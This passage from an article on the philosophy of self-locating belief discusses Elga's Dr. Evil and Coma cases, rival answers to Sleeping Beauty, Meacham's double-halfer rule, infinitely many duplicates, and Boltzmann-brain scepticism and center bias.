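However, this rule gives Al's awakening and the duplicate's the same weight, so it assumes an even split between them, as the appeal to repeated runs of Coma did.

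Elga's explanation of Beauty's change of mind further weakens the case for the third premise. According to Elga, her credence changes because she comes to treat her location in time as relevant to the toss. On Sunday she might have been unsure whether it was 1:01 or 1:02, but her credence in heads was 1/2 either way. When she wakes on Monday, her credence in heads is 1/2 on the supposition that it is Monday and zero on the supposition that it is Tuesday. Her overall credence is the weighted average of these, which is 1/3 because she is 2/3 confident that it is Monday.

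In Coma, the same thing happens to Al. He was sure who he was the night before, but when he wakes he is unsure, and his identity has become relevant to how the coin landed. If Beauty's credence can change without new information because her location has become relevant, so can Al's. This supports Azhar and colleagues' charge of circularity.

A thirder also has to be careful with Elga's complaint that Al could predict the night before that whoever woke would announce, "I made it!" Beauty can predict on Sunday that her credence in heads will drop to 1/3, and Elga uses this as a counterexample to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. Even a heavily qualified version of that principle implies that if you are certain what your credence will be tomorrow, and you will neither learn anything new nor suffer a mental mishap before then, you should have that credence today. If Beauty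 can rationally violate this principle, a change in Al's credence wouldn't be irrational merely because he could foresee it.

Changing the time of the toss doesn't help either. In Delayed Coma, the researchers could wait until both men were awake before tossing the coin. This would support the second premise, because a man who then learned that he was Al would be thinking about a coin that nobody had tossed yet. But the third premise concerns what he should think when he finds he is still awake after the toss. Staying awake is evidence of how the coin landed if he already has a view about which man he is.

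Bradley discusses a betting argument for 1/3 by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. If Beauty's credence in heads is always 1/2, a bookmaker can get her to bet £15 on tails on Sunday and £10 on heads at each awakening, all at even odds. If the coin lands heads, she loses £15 and wins £10. If it lands tails, she wins £15 and loses £10 twice. Either way, she loses £5 overall. Bradley replies that Beauty should allow for the extra losing bet she makes if the coin lands tails, but that this is no reason to change her credence.

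Bradley's reply wouldn't work in Coma, where exactly one man wakes to place a bet. Suppose Al stakes £90 in the evening to win £10 if the coin lands tails, which is fair given his confidence in tails. In the morning, whoever wakes is 50% confident of heads and bets £50 on it at even odds. If the coin lands heads, the evening bet loses £90 and the morning bet wins £50. If it lands tails, the evening bet wins £10 and the morning bet loses £50. The total loss is £40 in both cases.

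But if the coin lands tails, the duplicate loses the £50. Al's bets are sure to lose him money only if he counts the duplicate's losses as his own. Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates, so he could reasonably ignore this argument.

A more promising approach is to ask whose beliefs continue Al's from the night before. On his blog, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz treats Sleeping Beauty as a possible case of "epistemic fission", in which Beauty's state of belief on Sunday has two successors if the coin lands tails, one on Monday and one on Tuesday. In Coma there would be only one successor whichever way the coin landed, so Al's credence in each result could pass to the man who wakes. That would give a 10% credence in heads without requiring a rule for dividing credence between two men who are both awake.

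The duplicate would have to be as much a successor as Al is, and someone who trusts Al's memories might deny that. The approach is also hard to combine with thirding, since Schwarz says that every account of epistemic fission he knows of implies that Beauty should be a halfer. Bradley's thesis is also available only to halfers, so the people best placed to defend Elga's 10% are those who reject Elga's answer to Sleeping Beauty.

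### The double-halfer rule

Some halfers think that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes and should stay there if she learns that it is Monday. Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, defends this double-halfer position with a rule for updating on possible worlds before dividing credence within them. It starts from hypothetical priors, the credences that a person ought to have with no evidence at all. Given her present evidence, she then works out her credences as follows:

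1. She rules out every centered world that is incompatible with her evidence.
2. She divides her credence among the possible worlds that still contain at least one remaining centered world, in proportion to those worlds' priors.
3. Within each possible world, she divides that world's credence among the remaining centered worlds, in proportion to their priors.

According to double halfers, when Beauty learns that it is Monday, she rules out Tuesday but no possible world, so her credence in heads stays the same. The ratio of her credence in "heads and Monday" to her credence in "tails and Monday" does change. It was 2:1 if she had divided her credence in tails evenly between the days. In the interview with Carroll, Elga says this is where he and double halfers disagree, since his own argument assumes that the ratio stays the same.

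Meacham supports the rule with the example of someone watching an accurate clock. At 9:00 she is undecided between two possible worlds. At 9:01 she must replace all her centered worlds with later ones. If she updates directly on centered worlds, she needs a further principle connecting the earlier and later ones to guarantee that her credences in the two possible worlds stay the same. Under Meacham's rule, those credences stay the same without that principle, because the passing minute doesn't rule out either possible world.

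Suppose Al is 90% sure in Toss and Duplication that he is the original. In Coma, somebody wakes whichever way the coin lands, so waking doesn't rule out either result. Under Meacham's rule, Al's credence in heads therefore stays at 10%. He assigns that 10% to HeadsAl and the other 90% to TailsDup.

This is the number Elga wanted, and it doesn't depend on an even split. But it doesn't support the third premise, because this Al's conditional credence in heads, given "HeadsAl or TailsDup", is still 50%. Elga needs Al's credence in Coma to match that conditional credence, and under Meacham's rule the two match only if Al divides his credence evenly.

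Delayed Coma doesn't restore the connection. When Al finds he is still awake after five minutes, he rules out HeadsDup and TailsAl but neither result of the toss, so his credence in heads stays at 10%. Adlam separates Coma from the conditional credence in the same way, and in a footnote to *Against Self-Location* endorses the double-halfer answer to Sleeping Beauty as a consequence of the article's main thesis. Meacham adds a definite rule for updating, which a defender of an uneven split could use, but in Delayed Coma the rule has the same awkward consequence as Adlam's view.

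Meacham also admits that the rule has counterintuitive consequences when awakenings differ in trivial ways. Suppose that if the coin lands tails, Beauty wakes in a black room on Monday and a white room on Tuesday. If it lands heads, the researchers toss a second coin to choose the colour of her room on Monday. When she sees black, she rules out half of the heads worlds but none of the tails worlds, since every tails world includes an awakening in a black room. Her credence in heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3, and it would have dropped by the same amount if she had seen white.

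The same thing happens to an Al whom the researchers copy only on tails. If they put the original in a black room and the duplicate in a white one on tails, and choose the original's room at random on heads, then seeing either colour lowers his credence in heads from 10% to 1/19, the thirder's answer. Meacham thinks examples like this are too artificial to count heavily against the rule. But real awakenings would nearly always differ in some small way, such as a noise outside or a stray thought, so the double halfer's distinctive answer applies only if the awakenings match perfectly. Such differences matter less in Coma. If the researchers chose the waking man's room at random whichever way the coin landed, its colour would rule out the same share of heads worlds as tails worlds, and his credence in heads would stay at 10%.

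## Very many copies, infinite copies and Boltzmann brains

Al has only one duplicate, but the restricted indifference principle applies to any number of copies. Someone who doubts Elga's proof might still accept the principle because any uneven split of credence seems arbitrary. It is therefore worth asking whether its consequences are believable when the copies vastly outnumber the original.

Elga takes an example from the philosopher Hartry Field. A maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that a computer is feeding all of them experiences from a program labelled "Maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that some of the brains are in states just like his own, then under the principle, he should take seriously the possibility that he is one of them. If there are very many such brains, he should be confident that he is one.

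Elga's principle allows a bias against ordinary sceptical hypotheses, such as that nothing exists except one deluded brain. It doesn't allow the maintenance man a similar bias against being in a vat, because he already believes that the vats and the program exist and is unsure only where he is among them.

The principle also leads to the "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in the same state as his own and arranging to torture any that surrendered. When the threatening message arrived, he would think he was probably one of them and so ought not to surrender. The Philosophy Defense Force could respond by creating thousands of such brains and torturing any that did not surrender, and Dr. Evil could then create millions more brains of his own.

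A referee objected that Dr. Evil believes in the brains only because he remembers making them, and that if he trusts this memory, he should also trust that he isn't one of them. Elga replied that the memory shows what Dr. Evil did, but not that the person remembering it is Dr. Evil. He says the same about Dr. Evil's childhood memories. It is hard to see why Dr. Evil should worry about one duplicate but not worry more about a thousand, even though the brain race is a bizarre way to decide the fate of the Earth.

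### A thousand coloured cells

Weatherson describes a case in which the principle, as Elga words it, gives an absurd answer. Dr. Evil makes 999 duplicates of a student called Dakota and puts the thousand women in separate cells. The colours of the cells change in tiny steps from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green, so nobody could tell two neighbouring cells apart. Under the principle, each Dakota should therefore give any two neighbouring cells equal credence, and so give all thousand cells equal credence, even though a Dakota in a green cell can see that she isn't in a red one.

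Elga could deny that neighbouring cells are indistinguishable, or count two situations as similar only if they are indistinguishable from all the same situations. The problem doesn't arise for Builes, whose version of the principle is based on compatibility with a person's evidence rather than on indistinguishable experience. What Dakota sees rules out the red cells, so she divides her credence among the greenish ones.

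This version also leaves open what counts as evidence. Some philosophers think that when a woman sees her hands, her evidence includes the fact that she has hands. On that view, she could rule out being a brain in a vat, even one whose experiences feel just like hers, without violating Builes's principle.

Builes supports this version with his arguments about simplicity and about disagreement between twins. He adds that even if one location were simpler, someone occupies each, so the theory that you are in the simpler one and your twin is in the other is no simpler overall than the theory that swaps you.

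*Against Self-Location* denies that indifference is an a priori principle of rationality. It draws on Bertrand's paradox, in which different ways of treating the possibilities equally give different probabilities. Adlam also holds that self-locating credences make sense only in the first person, since an outsider who knows all the facts has nothing left to be uncertain of. If so, twins who each think "I am probably safe" don't disagree about anything an outsider could settle.

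### Infinitely many copies

Weatherson's main mathematical objection concerns Morgan, who learns that Dr. Evil has made infinitely many duplicates of her. Dr. Evil has numbered them all in invisible ink, starting with 0 for the original. If Morgan gives the same credence to having each number, that credence must be zero, since any positive amount repeated often enough would add up to more than 1.

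This violates countable additivity, an axiom of standard probability theory. Under this axiom, the probability that one of a list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities, even if the list is infinite, as long as its members can be numbered first, second, third and so on. Morgan is certain that she has some number, but her credences in the individual numbers add up to zero.

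The mathematician Bruno de Finetti rejected the axiom because it rules out an even distribution over the whole numbers. Weatherson uses an example to show a problem with rejecting it. Each Morgan has her serial number on her left leg. Suppose that Dr. Evil has also made all the Morgans immortal, wipes their memories every fifty years, and writes the number of wipes on each woman's right leg. How confident should Morgan be that the left number is at least as large as the right?

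If the left number is 57, only 58 of the infinitely many possible right numbers are small enough, so Morgan's credence should be zero. But if the right number is 68, only 68 possible left numbers are too small, so her credence should be 1. The first result holds for any left number, and the second for any right number. So Morgan can't rely on the natural rule that if her credence would be the same whatever the answer to some question, she should already have that credence. Weatherson finds this rule more plausible than indifference.

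Builes would rather give up countable additivity, which other puzzles about infinity have already called into question. He also offers a fallback that applies only to finite cases, and so not to Morgan's. If a possible world contains exactly n centered worlds compatible with your evidence, then your credence in each, given that this possible world is actual, should be 1/n.

Weatherson's other case is still a problem for it. Dr. Evil tells Odysseus that he is about to roll a fair die and will torture him if it lands on 6. Otherwise he will release Odysseus, make two duplicates of him as he was when he entered the room, and tell them the same story. He will then roll again, and either torture both duplicates or release them and make two duplicates of each. He will repeat this, rolling faster and faster, until he gets a 6. If he never does, he will torture everyone, but the chance of that is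 zero.

Odysseus knows that he might be a duplicate, but whoever he is, a fair die is about to decide his fate, so his credence in torture should apparently be 1/6. Then he considers how many Odysseuses there will have been in all. Dr. Evil tortures one if there is only one, two if there are three, and four if there are seven. The proportion tortured is always more than half, so Odysseus's credence in torture should apparently be more than 1/2.

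Every outcome with a nonzero chance involves finitely many copies, so Builes's finite principle applies to each and gives the same proportions. How bad this is depends on one's view of Sleeping Beauty. A Lewisian halfer can give each outcome its known chance and divide that evenly among the people in it. This makes the credence in torture about 62% and preserves countable additivity. But if Odysseus learned that he was the original, he would be about 69% confident that a fair die nobody had rolled yet would land on 6.

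A thirder weights each outcome by the number of people in it. The chance of reaching another round falls by only a sixth each time, while the number of new duplicates doubles, so the weights grow without limit and no scaling can make them add up to 1. Weatherson calculates that someone who combines indifference with a credence of 1/6 in each new roll must give zero credence to being any particular Odysseus, which again violates countable additivity.

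But the thirder's problem disappears if Dr. Evil must stop after, say, 100 rounds and release whoever is left. The outcome in which he tortures nobody is very unlikely, but it contains so many people that the thirder's credence in torture falls to exactly 1/6. This suggests that the problem comes at least as much from having no limit on the number of copies as from treating them equally.

### Boltzmann brains

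Huge numbers of deceived duplicates may arise by chance. If the universe lasts long enough after the stars have died, particles moving at random will occasionally form a working brain in empty space, called a Boltzmann brain. Its memories and experiences are accidental, and it usually exists only briefly. Each one is extremely improbable, but there could eventually be so many that most brains with exactly your present experiences are Boltzmann brains. Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, quote Carroll's assessment that the current best-fit model of cosmology arguably predicts a large number of them.

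The sceptical argument has two steps. First, scientific evidence supports a model in which most brains like yours are Boltzmann brains. Second, by indifference, you are then almost certainly one of them. This conclusion seems to undermine itself, because a Boltzmann brain's memories of reading about cosmology are worthless as evidence. Field's maintenance man has the same difficulty, since if he is a brain in a vat, he has never seen the vats. But if you decide on these grounds that you aren't a Boltzmann brain, you can trust the cosmology again, and the argument starts over.

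In *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, Elga (2025) argues that this instability is an illusion. He imagines that you swallow a pill from what you took to be an aspirin bottle and seem to read on the label that the bottle contains Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. Suppose you were certain beforehand that the label was accurate and that only Labelscramble could affect your eyesight. You would then see this description only if you had taken the drug, so you should conclude that you have. This reasoning relies on how likely the experience was under each hypothesis, and doesn't require you to trust your eyes.

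If the drug instead made people see a hundred random characters, it would almost never produce a readable description, and seeing one would be strong evidence that you hadn't taken it. Elga thinks something similar may be true of Boltzmann brains. They could have any jumble of experiences, so a coherent experience like yours is much more likely for a human being in a small universe. Someone who accepts indifference should then conclude that the universe is small, even if cosmologists seem to say otherwise. If the evidence for a large universe were overwhelming, this person might instead conclude that something is badly wrong, perhaps a conspiracy or a bout of insanity, and neither conclusion is unstable.

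Someone who rejects indifference can believe in a large universe full of Boltzmann brains and still be confident of being human. Elga doesn't say in this paper whether indifference is correct, although he defended it two decades earlier.

Builes suggests another way to avoid the problem, based on the view that only present things exist. If a possible world contains only what exists at one time, the Boltzmann brains of the far future don't share a world with you, and the principle doesn't apply to them. The principle would still apply to Al and his duplicate, who wake at the same time, but not to O'Leary's two awakenings, which happen at different times.

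### The dispute over indifference

Dogramaci and Schoenfield agree that coherent experience counts against being a Boltzmann brain, but they want to be able to accept the cosmology, so they reject indifference, arguing that it limits what anyone could learn. Let H be the hypothesis that at least 99% of the brains with your exact evidence are Boltzmann brains. From indifference and one further premise, they prove that your credence in H must stay below 1/2 even supposing you are an ordinary observer. This would be absurd, since an ordinary observer with good instruments could presumably discover that H was true.

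Their further premise, Defeat, is that if you suppose you are a Boltzmann brain, your credence in H should stay below 1/2, because your evidence would be random noise and so should not affect it.

In *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, Pittard replies that Defeat is false because H is only about brains with the same evidence as you. Suppose you seem to remember tossing 100 fair coins and getting 100 tails. Reliable observers will almost never have this memory, but a Boltzmann brain that seems to remember counting tails is as likely to "remember" 100 as any other number. Most brains with this memory could therefore be Boltzmann brains even in a universe where Boltzmann brains are fairly rare. So your evidence can make H probable even if that evidence is random noise.

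Pittard also applies their reasoning to a character picked at random from a computer simulation in which some characters have reliable beliefs and others have random ones. The reasoning leads to an equally absurd limit on what we could learn from a reliable character's beliefs. Nobody in this example is unsure who he is, so indifference between copies can't be the source of the absurdity.

Pittard thinks the real sceptical threat comes from scientists' apparent agreement that Boltzmann brains are superabundant. If indifference prevents you from believing this, then either the science is mistaken or you are wrong about what scientists think. Pittard concedes that the present evidence for superabundance is too weak to make the second option a serious worry. But if it seemed as strong as the evidence for many galaxies, you might have to consider that you were dreaming or being elaborately deceived.

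Dogramaci and Schoenfield have largely accepted his defence of indifference. In a later draft, *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues say that two of the earlier arguments rest on questionable assumptions, and that the remaining one shows only that indifference has the sceptical consequences everyone expected. They still think those consequences are a reason to look for an alternative.

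The draft mainly targets strong indifference, which is stronger than Elga's principle, so an objection to strong indifference is not automatically an objection to Elga's. Strong indifference gives every person and time in a possible world the same prior credence (the credence one should have before any evidence), even if their experiences are nothing alike. Elga's weak version requires this only where the evidence matches. It lets you start out nearly certain that nobody shares your exact experience, and so give very little credence to being a deceived brain without a human counterpart.

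### Bias against being deceived

Dogramaci and colleagues explore an alternative called center bias, the view that within one world, being an undeceived person deserves more credence than being a deceived one. They point out that many arguments for trusting our own faculties don't extend to other people's. For example, perhaps I must assume that I'm not deceived before I can inquire into anything, but I don't have to assume this about everyone else. They also note an odd consequence of indifference. If engineers were close to being able to put people's brains in vats, someone determined to avoid scepticism would have to be very confident that the project would fail.

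To see the drawback of the bias, suppose that only two people ever exist. The first is undeceived and exists on Monday, in a green room. She dies that night, and then a fair coin is tossed. If it lands heads, a deceived person comes into existence on Tuesday in a white room that looks green because of green lighting. If it lands tails, an undeceived person comes into existence instead, in a room that really is green.

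Suppose that being deceived gets a tenth of the credence of being undeceived, a discount factor of 0.1. The two Monday possibilities must have equal weight, because on Monday the coin is still untossed. The weights are then:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Tails | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The prior credence in heads is 1.1/3.1, or about 35%, although the coin is fair. With an even split, all four weights would be 1 and the credence would be 50%.

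A biased Al has the same problem in Coma. His memories of childhood are accurate and the duplicate's are not, so center bias favours being Al. With a discount factor of 0.1, he would be about 91% confident in Toss and Duplication that he was the original, and about 53% confident in Coma that a coin with a 10% chance of heads had landed heads. In Coma, as in the earlier case, the toss decides whether the person is deceived, so a bias about who one is also biases one's credence about the coin. Al can at least claim that waking up gave him evidence. The 35% is harder to defend, because one should have that credence before getting any evidence.

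Dogramaci and colleagues can restore the 50% by adding a "null center" to each world, which represents the possibility that the world is actual and you don't exist in it. Heads then gets 25% for Monday, 2.5% for Tuesday and 22.5% for your not existing, while tails gets 25% for each day. The prior for heads is 50% and stays there if you learn that it is Monday. But once you take into account that you exist, your credence in heads is 27.5/77.5, or about 35% again, so your existence is now evidence about the coin, as it is for a thirder.

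The draft also considers a rule without null centers, which gives heads and tails 50% each and applies the bias only within each world. Under this rule, someone who learned that it was Monday would be 20/31, or about 65%, confident of heads before anyone had tossed the coin. Lewis accepted a similar result for Sleeping Beauty.

Center bias also causes problems in more ordinary situations. Suppose your eyes are closed, and you know that when you open them you will see a wall that looks red. You think there is a 1% chance that trick lighting will make it look that way. If only the person who sees the trick counts as deceived, opening your eyes lowers your credence in the trick to about 0.1%, even though you see what you knew you would see. You could make yourself more confident that the lighting was normal just by choosing to look. Beauty's credence also changes predictably on the thirder view,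 but her case, unlike this one, involves memory loss.

One response is to apply the discount to a person's whole life if she is ever deceived, so that opening her eyes makes no difference. But suppose Harry and Sally wake with their eyes closed, unable to tell which of them they are, and a fair coin toss will soon determine whether they both live or both die. If they live, Harry will hallucinate. The bias now counts against being Harry in the world where they live, even before the toss. Combined with the null-center rule and the same discount factor, it implies that each of them should be about 65% confident that they will die.

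A defender of center bias could say that a person fooled by trick lighting isn't deceived in the relevant sense, but that sense is hard to define. If being deceived only required that things look different from how they are, someone who knowingly shone a red light on a white wall might have to become confident that the wall was red. If being deceived means that one's rational credences are inaccurate, the definition is circular, because center bias is supposed to help determine which credences are rational. Dogramaci and colleagues say they don't yet have a principled definition that discounts Boltzmann brains without also discounting the people in these puzzles.
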